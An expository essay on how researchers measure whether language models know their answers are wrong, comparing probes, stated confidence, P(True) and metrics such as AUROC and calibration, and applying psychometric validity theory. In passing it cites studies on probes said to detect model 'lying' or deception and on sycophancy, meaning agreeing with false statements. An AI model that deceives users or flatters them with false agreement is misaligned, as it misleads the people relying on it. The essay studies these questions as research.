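# Convergent and discriminant validity of claims that a language model knows when it is wrong

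## What it means to say a model knows it is wrong

A language model is a program that generates text, some of which is false. Since 2022, researchers have reported that such a model "knows what it knows", or knows when it is wrong. They base these claims on different kinds of evidence. Some groups ask the model how sure it is, while others read the numbers inside it as it works, or give it a second try and count the errors it corrects. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and finds no clear definition of the term for language models. Some of the studies it cites report reflective behaviour, and others conclude that models are still far from giving useful confidence judgements. Some of that conflict probably arises because the studies measured different things.

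*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for 14 × 14 and answers 197 instead of 196. An answer is correct if it is right by a standard outside the model, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests or a checked proof. Everything else a researcher could record about the answer 197 is a measure that may or may not agree with its correctness.

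### Six measures of one wrong answer

The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model used in the early studies, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, and one of these tokens is added to the text. A hidden state depends only on the text up to and including its own token. The state at the end of "197" can therefore carry information about the finished answer but not about a later question.

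Token probability, the probability the model gave to "197" as it wrote it, is the easiest measure to compute. For longer answers, researchers usually average the log probabilities of the tokens. A high value means that the string was a likely continuation, not that it is true. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports that OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates". The first sentence is shorter, and it probably appears several times in the training text.

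A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. A researcher collects many answers, marks each one right or wrong, and fits the weights so that right answers get high scores. The probe then scores the hidden state at the end of "197". The researcher doesn't ask the model to judge its answer, and the score's accuracy comes partly from the classifier and its labelled examples.

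Stated confidence is what the model expresses when asked. It can be a percentage, a phrase like "almost certain", or a choice to keep or withdraw the answer. Self-judgement is the yes-or-no version, in which the model says whether its own answer is right. In Lu's example, the prompt asks the model whether it believes the answer above is correct, and the model puts a probability of 0.86 on "Yes".

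A verifier is a model that receives a question and an answer and returns a verdict on the answer. It may be the model that wrote the answer or a different one. If it is the same model, its verdict differs from self-judgement in little besides the wording of the prompt. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that in their set-up a model had no way to distinguish tokens it had written from tokens a third party supplied.

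One can also ask for a second attempt and see whether 197 turns into 196, stays put, or turns into some other wrong number.

The last measure, error localization, means identifying the step where the reasoning went wrong, so it requires written steps. Suppose the model had written 14 × 10 = 140, then 14 × 4 = 57, then 140 + 57 = 197. The error is in the second step. The third step correctly adds the wrong number, so a checker that flags the third step instead of the second has not located the error.

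These six need not agree. The self-judgement of 0.86 is already high for a wrong answer, and a probe on the same answer could easily give a low score.

### Scores over many answers

A single answer can't show whether the measure separates correct answers from wrong ones, so researchers compute it on hundreds or thousands of answers and summarise the results. The most common summary is AUROC, the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the ranking, and its value for all answers pooled together can differ considerably from its value when only answers to the same question are compared.

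Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. To measure the mismatch, researchers sort *n* answers by confidence into *B* bins and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b*, $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the fraction that are right. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so each has a weight of one tenth. A bin with an average confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.60 has a gap of 0.26 and adds 0.026 to the total, for which the best possible value is zero.

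AUROC and calibration error can favour different measures of confidence. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports both for Google's Gemma 3 27B on about 7,200 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.13, while token probability had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.20. Token probability was therefore slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it matched the actual rate of correct answers less closely.

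Flip accuracy has no settled definition, and people use it for two different tests. In one, the verdict flip, the researcher swaps a right answer for a wrong one and sees whether the checker's verdict changes. *Euston* (2026) describes such a test for a model trained against mathematical sycophancy, the habit of going along with false statements. The test used 200 pairs, each a sound statement and a corrupted copy. The model gave the two statements different verdicts in 41% of pairs, and it judged both correctly in 84.1% of those. It gave the same verdict twice on the remaining pairs. With those ties counted as half correct, it scored 64% over all pairs.

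In an answer flip, the model itself changes the answer after someone asks it to reconsider. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) uses one rate for wrong answers that become right and another for right answers that become wrong. A verdict flip gives neither rate. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) explains that a verdict alone yields false positives and false negatives without changing any answer, so it can't repair or spoil one.

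A detector can be good at identifying wrong answers and still be of little help in correcting them. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. Replacing every flagged answer with a second attempt corrected 58 of the wrong answers but made 50 of the 67 right ones wrong, for a net gain of eight correct answers.

Scoring rules for error localization vary in strictness. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) accepts only the exact first wrong step. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the rate at which a method finds that step and the rate at which it passes fully correct workings as error-free. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) counts a hit when the chosen step is within two steps of the labelled one, so any line in the three-line working for 14 × 14 would count.

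### Five claims inside one phrase

"The model knows it is wrong" can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Something in the model predicts correctness. The usual evidence is an AUROC above 0.5 for a probe, for token probability or for stated confidence.
2. The signal concerns this answer and not only the difficulty of the question. A score that merely fell on hard questions and rose on easy ones would do well on a mixed test. It would also rate 197 highly, because 14 × 14 is easy. Researchers reply with comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question, with verdict flips, or with error localization, since naming the second line takes some response to the working itself.
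3. The signal tracks correctness and not the model's opinion of its answer. Most of the time the two coincide and an ordinary test cannot separate them. The answer 197 is useful because they conflict: a correctness signal should come out low on it and a self-judgement signal high. Good evidence consists of many such conflicts, though people often offer a plain probe result instead.
4. The model has this information about itself in a way that outsiders do not. This is privileged knowledge. The standard test sets a probe on the model's own hidden states against a probe on another model's states for the same question. Stated confidence often stands in as evidence here too, and it is weak evidence, because an outside verifier might have been just as doubtful about the same answer.
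5. The model uses the signal. The evidence offered is behaviour, such as withdrawn answers and successful second attempts, or, more directly, experiments that alter the hidden states and watch the behaviour change.

A model can act on a confidence signal that is a mediocre guide to correctness, so evidence of use does not establish every other claim in the list. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) shifted the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. The model declined to answer less often when shifted towards high confidence and more often when shifted towards low confidence, which is strong evidence of use. Yet in all four models they analysed, stated confidence independently predicted the decision to decline, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probability did.

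In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) predicted whether a small model would succeed from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.758 on logic puzzles. None of Kirin's attempts to improve the model's answers with this signal worked, and nothing in the experiments shows that the model itself uses it.

### The early studies

Much of the subject's present form comes from 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, on models of up to 52 billion parameters. They sampled an answer from a model, showed it back to the model with the options True and False, and measured the probability of True, which they named P(True). With worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably calibrated, and answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than the model's answers in general. Without the examples, P(True) was typically close to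 0.5.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested a method that uses only the question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used them to train the model, through an added output, to predict whether it would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.62 on grade-school mathematics problems, a type of question it had not been trained on.

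"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also considers whether P(IK) reflects how hard a question is for anyone. It compares two models with different training data on the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model gave higher values to the questions it could answer, but only by about six points (0.463 against 0.408 for one of them). Some of the signal was therefore specific to the model, but much of it probably reflected the difficulty of the question.

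Azaria and Mitchell used a model's hidden states to predict whether a sentence was true. They assembled about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling templates with table entries. For the false sentences, they used an entry from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They trained a small network on the hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, while asking OPT directly whether a sentence was true was barely more accurate than guessing.

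Azaria and Mitchell (2023) titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, but their results fall well short of showing lying. Other people had written nearly all of the test sentences, and the model only read them. On 245 sentences that OPT had generated itself, the classifier's accuracy was around 60%, rising to about 70% at best after they tuned the cut-off. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, later objected that synthetic sentences of this kind are unrealistic and a poor basis for conclusions about a model's own text.

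*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined whether a model is hiding something when probes of its internal states separate true from false better than its answers do. It tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes beat the models' direct answers every time, by under one point in some cases and by more than twenty in one. The paper then sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the answer each were. In most, at least one was unsure, or the probe and the answers did well on different questions. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong, which earlier writers had likened to deception, were common in only one of the three sets, and the probe also made many errors on that set.

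The probes did better partly because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the model in these comparisons was given none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, asking it directly worked better than probing the original model on two of the three sets. They also note that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

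### What later work changed

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal of whether an answer is correct is concentrated in the answer tokens, such as the "197" in a longer sentence. For one Mistral model on trivia, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. P(True) in its standard form scored 0.66. The probes did not generalize between tasks that require different skills, which counts against the view that they detect a general representation of truth.

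By 2026 researchers were testing the narrower claims directly. Kirin compared pairs of answers to the same logic question, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, so question difficulty cannot fully explain its scores there. Lu gathered conflicts like the one over 197 from four models. Probes built from correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, as they would if they were detecting the model's own judgement. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged knowledge on questions where one model was right and another wrong. They found that a model's own hidden states had a modest advantage in factual recall and none in mathematics.

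Tran (2026) later studied the disagreement between measures directly in *Not One Belief*, recording stated confidence, token probability, a probe's score and P(True) on the same conversations, in which a user pushed back on the model's answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even where accuracy held steady or rose. Token probability often rose on the same turns. The probe's score rose both for answers that stayed wrong and for answers that switched to the right one, and P(True) hardly moved unless the user argued for a wrong answer. The probe result is the least certain, because on four of the other models it did not hold up on questions outside the probe's training set.

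Tran concludes that two measures cannot both estimate one underlying confidence if they respond to different interventions and disagree on the same transcript. That seems a little quick, because two measures can share a common part and still disagree if each is also affected by how it is taken. One might also depend on the number of turns, for example, and the other on the fluency of a repeated answer. But researchers would then have to show that the common part exists. Psychologists, who have the same problem with their own tests, look for agreement between measures, which they call convergent validity.

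## How psychologists test whether a measure measures what it claims

The standard way to look for that common part comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959). *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* treats every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines a trait the tester wants to measure with a procedure that could also be used to measure something else. For example, a classmate's rating of a child's courtesy depends on both how courteous the child is and how that classmate tends to rate people. Psychologists call the property a test is meant to measure its "construct", and the variation in scores that comes from the procedure "method variance".

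The halo effect was an early case. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence had a correlation of .63 with ratings of their voices. (A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) Nobody had reason to expect such a close link. The raters had probably formed a general impression of each teacher that influenced both ratings.

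Agreement between two measures is therefore evidence for a construct only to the extent that the methods are independent. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Reliability is agreement between two very similar attempts to measure the same thing, and validity is agreement between two attempts that differ as much as possible. Agreement between two probes trained on the same labels at neighbouring layers is close to the reliability end. Agreement between a percentage rating and P(True) probably is too, since both come from asking the model about its answer. A probe and a stated rating differ more, although the model computes its rating from the same hidden states that the probe reads.

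Besides convergent validity, Campbell and Fiske required discriminant validity, meaning that a test should not correlate too highly with tests of something else. Their classic example of a test that fails this requirement is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its subtests for remembering faces, getting jokes and recognising mental states correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but with subtests of mental alertness at .29 to .40, even when the two subtests used different kinds of task. The scores therefore gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

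### Campbell and Fiske's four criteria

Two measures of one trait can't reveal how much of their agreement comes from the method. For that a researcher needs at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and a table of all the correlations between them. This table is the multitrait-multimethod matrix. One of the earliest that Campbell and Fiske found used data from 1934 on the personalities of schoolchildren. One method was ratings by classmates, and the other was a word-association test. The correlations between the two methods were:

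| Word-association test | Courtesy, by peers | Honesty, by peers | Poise, by peers | School drive, by peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | **.13** | .14 | .10 | .14 |
| Honesty | .06 | **.12** | .16 | .08 |
| Poise | .01 | .08 | **.10** | .02 |
| School drive | .12 | .15 | .14 | **.16** |

The bold values pair two measures of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske compare them with the rest of the matrix in four ways.

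1. Two methods of measuring one trait should agree, with a correlation clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Here the values run from .10 to .16, which is very weak.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations of either measure with a different trait measured by the other method. In the table, each bold value should be the highest in its row and its column. Only school drive passes.
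3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Among the peer ratings these ran from .63 to .78, so every trait fails badly.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method one uses. Honesty and poise were among the less closely related pairs in the peer ratings (.65) but the most closely related pair on the association test (.37).

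The first criterion concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske concluded that this matrix showed "almost total invalidity". Children whom their classmates rated as honest also got high ratings for courtesy and drive, and ratings of different traits agreed with each other almost as well as ratings of the same trait did.

The third criterion is hard to meet, and Campbell and Fiske thought failing it was probably typical of research on individual differences. Their best data were ratings of 124 first-year clinical psychology students on 22 traits by teammates, staff and the students themselves. Self-rated assertiveness correlated at .46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness, a good result by the standards of the field, but it correlated slightly more, at .48, with their ratings of talkativeness. Campbell and Fiske still kept the trait.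 They wanted some convergence between distinct methods, not complete agreement, and used the criteria to see which measures needed work.

### An invented matrix for a language model

Suppose that a researcher has a large set of answers from one model, to questions of mixed difficulty. The two constructs are the correctness of this answer (C) and the easiness of the question (E). The two methods are a probe (P) and a stated rating (S), which gives four scores for each answer:

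- CP comes from a probe trained to predict whether the answer is right.
- EP comes from a probe trained to predict how many other models get the question right.
- CS is the model's rating of how likely its answer is to be right.
- ES is the model's rating of how easy the question is for others.

All the correlations below are invented for illustration.

| | CP | EP | CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EP | .70 | | |
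| CS | **.35** | .33 | |
| ES | .40 | **.60** | .65 |

The two correctness measures correlate at .35. This meets the first criterion, so a paper that reported only this number could say that the probe and the stated rating converge. The second criterion requires .35 to exceed both .33 and .40. The correctness measures fail it because the probe's correctness score correlates more strongly with the model's rating of the question (.40) than with its rating of the answer (.35). They fail the third criterion by much more, because .35 is about half of .70 and .65. The easiness measures correlate at .60, which meets the second criterion by being well above .40 and .33 but falls a little short of the .70 and .65 in the third. The fourth criterion compares the pattern of relations among constructs, and two constructs have only one relation, so it can't be applied here.

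It is possible to estimate how much of the .35 is due to easiness. Assume that the two methods share no method variance and that easiness affects each score in a linear way. The correlation of CP with ES is then the product of two quantities, the weight of easiness in CP and its weight in ES. The same goes for CS with EP. Multiplying these two correlations and dividing by the correlation of EP with ES leaves only the weights in the two correctness scores:

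$$\frac{r_{CP,ES}\times r_{CS,EP}}{r_{EP,ES}}=\frac{.40\times .33}{.60}=.22$$

Easiness alone would make the two correctness measures correlate at .22, over 60% of the correlation the researcher observed. The remaining .13 could come from a signal about the answer itself or from some third property that affects both scores, such as the length of the answer.

Researchers on language models usually have an answer key for correctness, while psychologists have none for courtesy. Checking a score against the key is still not enough, because a score that tracks only easiness would also pass. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a minimal example of a score that gets a perfect test result but also depends on a second property. Let *T* be the target property and *N* a nuisance property, each either 0 or 1. One score is *T*, and the other is *T* + α*N*, with α between 0 and 1. The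 second score is at least 1 when *T* = 1 and at most α when *T* = 0. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when *N* changes and *T* stays the same.

Klein then measured this in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one setting, the probes were meant to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, and the nuisance was the review's opinion of the food. Klein made the two opinions agree in 90% of the training reviews, then edited test reviews so that only the opinion of the food changed. Among probes whose AUROCs on Qwen were equivalent to within .01, the edit moved the "service" score by .54 to .83 of the gap between good and bad service. Across the four settings, the rank correlation between a probe's AUROC and its sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −.61 to +.38, so choosing the most accurate probe did not reliably reduce that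 sensitivity. Balancing the training data removed most of the effect. Klein did not test probes for correctness, but they could similarly respond to how easy a question is, because they are usually trained on data in which easier questions are more often answered correctly.

The easiness of a question is also a serious rival explanation for a model's stated confidence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes in passing that lower confidence on questions that look difficult can make a system more dependable without reflecting any self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found something close to this in 20 models. They asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, a single factor accounted for most of the pattern in the replies. The models largely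 agreed on which questions were hard but differed in how readily they said yes.

Moran and Whiting also looked at cases in which one model said it could answer a question and another said it could not. The confident model was barely more likely to do better, and this advantage disappeared once they accounted for some models being better overall. Mathematics was an apparent exception, but the models' reasoning showed that some had tried to solve the problem when asked only about their confidence. The study is good evidence that these judgements mostly reflect how difficult a question is for models in general. But most of the judgements were about a question rather than a finished answer, so they could be expected to depend on the question's difficulty. A rating of a particular answer could reflect more than that.

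### Reliability sets a ceiling

A low correlation between two measures does not always mean that they measure different things. One of them may just be noisy. Only the repeatable part of a score can be expected to correlate with anything else, so the reliabilities of two measures limit the correlation between them:

$$|r_{xy}|\le\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities. A researcher could estimate a probe's reliability by training it twice on separate halves of the labelled answers and correlating the two sets of scores on new answers. For a stated rating, the researcher could ask the model for the rating again in different words. If the reliabilities are .5 and .8, the ceiling on the observed correlation is √(.5 × .8) = .63. If the observed correlation is .35, the estimated correlation without the noise is .35/.63, or about .55.

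This correction gives a fairer reading of the invented .35, but the correctness measures still fail the second criterion because the rival correlations must be corrected too. If the rating of easiness also has a reliability of .8, its correlation with the correctness probe rises from .40 to .63. Noise doesn't explain the low correlation between the schoolchildren's courtesy scores either. The reliabilities were .82 for the peer ratings and .28 for the association test, so the correlation could have been as high as .48, far above the observed .13.

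The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Two probes that read the same hidden state can easily violate this assumption, because anything odd about that state affects both scores. In the invented matrix, CP and EP correlate at .70, which would be above the ceiling if their reliabilities were .5 and .8. A researcher who found such values should suspect shared error before concluding that correctness and easiness are nearly the same.

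Campbell and Fiske add that a trait's correlations are lower in a sample where the trait varies little. Researchers can use this with language models by comparing only answers to the same question. The question's difficulty then can't vary, so any remaining agreement between the measures must have another source.

### Answers or models as the unit

The correlations for schoolchildren were calculated across children, and the invented ones across answers from one model. Many studies of language models give each model a single score on each measure and correlate those scores across models. The two kinds of correlation can differ. Suppose that probes and stated ratings are both more accurate in larger models. Probe accuracy and rating accuracy will then correlate strongly across models, even though the probe and the rating might pick out quite different answers as wrong within each model.

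A language model's size is a common cause of this kind. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to results from a public leaderboard. The method that psychologists use to extract abilities from human test scores produced one dominant factor, which seemed to reflect mainly the size of each language model. Studies also usually include few language models. The matrix in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) is based on 25, and with that sample size the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .35 runs from about −.05 to .65.

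Changing the unit can also change the result within one data set. *EviDial* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's matrix to judgements of whether nine symptoms of depression could be assessed, using five protocols as the methods. Measures of the same symptom by different methods correlated at .738 on average, and measures of different symptoms by the same method at .309. When the paper subtracts each participant's average from their scores, the first figure falls to .620 and the second to −.069. The apparent link between different symptoms therefore came from general differences between participants, while most of the agreement about each symptom remained. For a correctness measure, subtracting each question's average from the scores of its answers would similarly remove general differences between questions.

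### Statistical objections to the matrix

Campbell and Fiske judged their matrices by eye. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews statisticians' objections to this approach: raw correlations mix the relation between two traits with measurement error, the criteria have no significance tests, and the distinction between a trait and a method is often unclear.

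The lack of tests matters for the invented matrix, where the correctness measures fail the second criterion by .05. With 200 answers, the standard error of that difference is also about .05, so the failure could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about .024, and the failure is just large enough to take seriously. The failure on the third criterion is large enough to be clear in either sample.

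From the 1970s, statisticians stopped inspecting correlation matrices and instead used models that estimate a separate factor for every trait and every method. The most natural of these models often fails to reach a solution or returns negative variances, which, according to Marsh and colleagues, can happen even on simulated data that fit its assumptions. The more stable versions restrict how methods can affect scores, and experts disagree on which version to use.

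Marsh and colleagues therefore revise the original criteria in three ways. Where possible, they measure each construct with several questions, so that they can estimate correlations free of measurement error. They test each criterion formally. They also give traits and methods equal status, so that a "method" can itself be worth studying. For example, a language model's tendency to give high confidence ratings is a nuisance when measuring correctness but the main topic in research on overconfidence.

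They tried this on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, measuring five constructs, such as self-concept and achievement, in each of five subjects. The same construct in different subjects correlated at .43 on average. This was .28 higher than the correlation between different constructs in different subjects, so the second criterion was clearly met. But it was only .04 higher than the correlation between different constructs in the same subject, and for mathematics there was no difference. Better statistics made the third criterion testable, but it was still hard to meet.

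### Networks and causes

A matrix tests a measure against a few rivals that the researcher chose in advance. Campbell and Fiske admitted that discriminant evidence can therefore never be complete, because a measure that differs from B and C may still be the same as D. Four years earlier, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had proposed a broader idea, the nomological network, which is a web of constructs, observable measures and predicted relations between them. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the web, and a measure gains support when its correlations match the predictions.

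The nomological network for a signal that an answer is wrong might predict that the signal strengthens when someone replaces a right answer with a wrong one, is stronger for answers the model later withdraws, and does not depend on answer length. None of these results alone would establish whether the signal tracks error. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends drawing up such a network before building any test, so that the researcher knows which results would count against it.

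Denny Borsboom, a Dutch psychologist, and two colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In their view, correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". A thermometer is valid because heat makes the liquid expand, and it would still be valid if temperature correlated with nothing else of interest.

Freiesleben considers the causal account of validity too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, and research on models' internals has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviours. That seems right for reasoning. But a signal of error is narrower, and researchers can directly alter a model's hidden states, which they cannot do with a trait such as a child's courtesy. The causal account may therefore be more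 workable here than Freiesleben allows.

He also describes a third account, developed by Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, in which researchers justify particular uses of a score and leave open what the score reflects. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) takes this approach, offering response-validity indices to screen for whether a model's confidence is informative, not whether the model has genuine metacognition.

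Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities when two measures of the same construct disagree: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or there is no single trait to measure. Before concluding from Tran's conversations that there is no single confidence to measure, a researcher would have to rule out faulty measures. Freiesleben, writing about conflicts between theory and data in general, suggests that researchers should usually doubt the benchmark first, because methods for building benchmarks are still immature.

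### Standards for a belief inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for judging whether a representation inside a model counts as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that what a probe reads from the representation is mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the truth, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because researchers can only test it on settled facts. On those facts, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "believed by most Westerners", and a probe could have learned any of these. Earlier work on Azaria and Mitchell's probes had shown how serious this problem can be. The original sentences contained no negations, and when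 Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

**Coherence** means that the probe's scores fit together. If the probe gives a sentence a high score, it should give the negation a low score and a paraphrase about the same score. Its scores for combinations of sentences should also be consistent with its scores for the parts. A researcher can test this without knowing which sentences are true. But many other properties are coherent in the same way, and "most Westerners believe this" is at least nearly so. Coherence alone therefore can't identify belief either.

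**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason for wanting it. Without uniformity, nobody could use a probe on questions whose answers are unknown, where it would be most useful. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in the hidden states that separates true from false could differ even between statements about cities and their negations.

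**Use** means that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers test this by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes as expected. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If an experimenter changes the model's representation of a noun from plural to singular, the next verb should change too. The expected effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to achieve, since a truthful speaker and a deceptive one would use the same belief differently.

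The philosopher Jacqueline Harding argued in 2023 for a further requirement, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this but think their standards already cover it, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. For a correctness probe, the requirement is harder to meet than this suggests. Researchers usually train the probe to match an answer key and count any disagreement with the key as the probe's error. But if a model internally represented 197 as the right answer to 14 × 14, a probe that read that state accurately would disagree with the key. To distinguish a mistaken model from a mistaken probe, researchers need evidence other than the key, such as whether the model goes on to defend the answer or builds further steps on it.

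The four standards are mostly about convergence, meaning that the readings should agree with the truth, with each other and with behaviour. Campbell and Fiske's criteria also require a researcher to name a rival property and test against it. None of the four standards requires this, although Herrmann and Levinstein discuss rival properties at length.

### Construct validity in recent model evaluation

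By 2026 several groups had begun to apply these ideas to language models, with uneven results. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares two ways of drawing psychological profiles from text. Measures of the same trait correlated at .06 on average, and measures of different traits correlated about as weakly. Low correlations between different traits are informative only when measures of the same trait agree, because two columns of random numbers would also correlate weakly. The second result therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that neither method confuses one trait with another.

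Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a matrix in which the methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing or translating it. If a model's answers shift only under translation, they attribute the shift to the method. If the answers shift under every change, they call the model unstable. Their framework assumes that a small change in wording makes a small change in meaning, so they exclude arithmetic, formal logic and code, where a single character can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Correctness is easiest to establish in these areas, so the scheme is of little use for studying whether a model knows it is wrong.

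The largest effort is by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Rankings from reasoning benchmarks were about as similar to rankings from knowledge benchmarks as they were to one another, which is a failure of discriminant validity. A popular test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias. The right answer to its questions is often "not answerable", and a model can miss that because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

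Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones did come out as clearly different, as the benchmarks' designers intended. However, the cases in this study are models, and Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, so some of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge may only mean that strong models are good at both.

They also tested for method variance, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal in three formats: multiple choice, free answers checked for an exact match, and free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a concept did (regression weights of .275 and .138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the weight for format rose to .526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Studies of whether a model knows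 it is wrong differ in format at least as much, since some score a ranking of answers, some a percentage and some a changed verdict.

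## Why AUROC, calibration and flip accuracy can disagree about one signal

Two studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same confidence signal purely because they use different metrics. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the model gives every right answer a confidence of .99 and every wrong answer .98. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is .985 and the accuracy is .5, so the calibration error in a single bin is .485, close to the .5 maximum for this accuracy. A system that flags answers with a confidence below .5 would catch none of the errors.

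Conversely, suppose a model gets half of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of .5. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is .5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence.

Flip accuracy can give a third result because it depends on the cutoff. When a researcher replaces a right answer with a wrong one, the first model's confidence falls from .99 to .98. The verdict never changes if the cutoff is .5 and changes every time if it is .985.

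These disagreements are not evidence about what the model has represented. A researcher with some labelled answers could replace .99 with 1 and .98 with 0, which would make the first model's calibration perfect without changing its AUROC. Replacing scores in this way cannot improve the second model's AUROC, because its scores contain no information about individual answers. Calibration error is therefore poor evidence on whether something in a model predicts correctness, since it can be large when the prediction is perfect and zero when there is no prediction.

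*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a less extreme example. Model A always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Model A has the lower calibration error, but only Model B's confidence helps a user decide which answers to trust.

Real models can come close to the constant score. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) asked small models to rate their confidence numerically and found that some gave the same rating on up to 97% of questions. The AUROCs were still above chance, from .527 to .683, because of the few answers with lower ratings. For example, if half of the answers are wrong and 3% of all answers get a lower rating, all of them wrong, the AUROC is .53. The paper concludes that a system cannot act on such a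 signal. That is slightly too strong, because a system could withhold the few low-rated answers, though it would have no basis for choosing among the rest.

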